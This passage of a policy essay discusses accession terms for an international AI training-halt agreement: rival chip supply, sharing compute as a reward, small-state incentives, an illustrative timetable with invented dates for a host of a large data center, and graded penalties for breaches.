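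The five would still build their own supply if members raised the penalties to 120, but they would join if members instead offered benefits that cut the cost of joining to 30. The example leaves out how hard chips are to make, which is the main reason to doubt that such a bloc would succeed quickly. But it suggests that members should make a good offer before many states have refused, and that heavier penalties may not make up for a bad offer.

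China's behavior gives some support to the worry. According to Bessent, it has ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it can buy under license, while it tries to build its own supply, which he thinks is probably many years behind. Even so, a country that expects to be cut off again may prefer its own worse chips to a rival's better ones. An agreement without China would face a large rival supplier from the start. If the United States and China both belonged, along with Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, the most likely rivals would lack several of the companies they needed.

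### Could shared computing power spread capability?

Offering computing power as a reward may train more people to build the systems the agreement is meant to prevent, because a state that receives time on a cluster gains engineers who know how to run one. MIRI wants to offer remote access, which already worries the American government, as the Commerce Department's November restrictions show.

Under the draft, members could conduct medium-sized training runs only with approved techniques and with inspectors present, and would not automatically see one another's models. The draft is looser on chip sales, presuming approval for any member. It would be safer to offer new members remote use of finished models first, then supervised training for narrow purposes such as medical imaging, and large deliveries of chips last. This would still spread some knowledge, which members would have to weigh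 against the chance that a state left out would learn the same things without supervision.

### What would a small state gain?

MIRI concedes that small countries may hesitate, because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies and they have little intelligence capacity. Under the draft, only council members pay into the regular budget, which partly addresses this objection, but a small state would still have to pass laws and control its imports.

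The penalties would also mean little to such a state, because a country with eight advanced chips and no AI exports has almost nothing to lose from a chip embargo or a ban on its services. Whether or not it joins, it can download many existing models, and it benefits if the halt makes the world safer.

Members should therefore pay for the country's participation and offer something it can use soon, such as help defending its hospitals and banks from AI-assisted attacks. The risk of smuggling and secret clusters gives them a reason to do so. If it still refuses, members can watch its chip imports and keep the offer open. Recruiting a small country that already hosts a very large data center is more urgent.

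### Illustrative terms for a host state

The following terms are illustrative, and their dates are invented. A state applies to join an existing agreement that uses the 10^24 limit. The state has few AI companies of its own, but a company from a member state owns a data center there with 100,000 H100-equivalents. The data center's engineers and customers are mostly abroad.

The application should include the company's written consent to inspections, to records of who uses the chips, and to immediate shutdown on the host's order, because the state's promise would be worth little if the company could ignore it. The company's home government should promise not to support a claim for compensation if the host stops a job under the agreement. Without that promise, a small host might hesitate to halt work at a $3 billion site for fear of an expensive case under an investment treaty.

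| Date | What the state must do | What the members provide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 January 2028: application | Declare all large clusters, keep to the training limit, stop chip transfers, and admit inspectors within seven days | Urgent incident warnings, monitoring equipment, and a right to comment on new rules |
| 31 January 2028: application accepted | Answer the reviewers' questions | A final list of conditions |
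| 1 February to 31 May 2028: review | Show that the regulator can halt a job within minutes | Engineers and legal advisers |
| 30 June 2028: vote on provisional membership | Put temporary orders into force where permanent laws are not ready | A decision, or automatic entry if the findings are favorable and members fail to vote |
| 1 July 2028: provisional membership | Host resident inspectors and approve medium-sized training runs only with them | Routine incident reports and remote use of finished models |
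| 1 January 2029: midpoint check | Pass an unannounced inspection and a simulated incident | Supervised computing time and small batches of replacement chips |
| 30 June 2029: vote on full membership | Have permanent laws in place and file incident reports in the full common format | A decision on the same terms as before |
| 1 July 2029: full membership | Continue all earlier duties | A full vote, eligibility for council seats, and access to sensitive reports for officials who pass security checks |

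The duties that can safely wait would have later dates. The state would have to set up its own inspectorate by 31 December 2029, send experts to joint testing from July 2031 and pay full dues from July 2033. The company would pay for the inspectors at its site from the start.

If the company came from a non-member state, the host might not get the home government's promise. The site could then run finished models under inspection, but should not train anything until that government agreed or the company sold the site to an owner that accepted the terms.

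### What happens after a breach

A late register would bring a written warning and, after 14 days, a pause in chip deliveries. If inspectors could not enter the site for 24 hours, deliveries and remote computing would stop automatically, and the company would have to switch off the chips until inspectors returned.

The draft by Scher and colleagues gives an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain it. A suspected violation of the training limit needs a faster response, because this data center could complete about forty runs of 10^24 operations in five days. The host should therefore halt the suspicious job before investigating it.

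If the chips cost $3 billion and last five years, a false alarm that stops all of them for five days would waste about $8 million of their value, besides the lost business. The members' common fund should compensate the company for a mistaken shutdown, so that inspectors and the host are less afraid to order a shutdown when they suspect a violation.

The penalty for a real violation should depend on who was responsible:

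- If the company broke the rules and the state stopped it and reported it promptly, the company would lose its license, but the state's timetable would not change.
- If the state was careless, it would lose its latest benefits and repeat the current stage.
- If the state ordered or concealed the run, an applicant would be rejected and a provisional member would lose all its benefits except urgent warnings. A full member would face suspension of its vote.

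The limit and inspections would continue for provisional and full members. Treating the first case leniently gives a host a reason to report what it finds. If the state lost its membership over every violation, its officials might prefer to help the company hide one.

### The most disputable choice

These terms require the state to obey the training limit from the day it applies, almost six months before the members vote. The state gives up something valuable while the members can still reject its application. A cautious government might delay applying for this reason, and the company might move its next data center to a country that doesn't plan to apply.

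The alternative is for the limit to take effect when provisional membership begins, on 1 July 2028. But between the application and that date, the data center could complete a single run about 1,500 times larger than the limit. The company would have a strong reason to hurry because it would know when the limit was coming. Waiting until July would be reasonable for a state with only eight chips.

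For this host, the early limit seems worth the risk of deterring an application, provided that the members also stand to lose from delay. The state's duties would end immediately if the reviewers had not reported by 30 June, or if the members rejected it despite favorable findings. It could also withdraw its application on thirty days' notice, with inspectors staying until the last day. A government could still withdraw to train a large model, but the members would have a month's warning and could stop supplying the site with parts.
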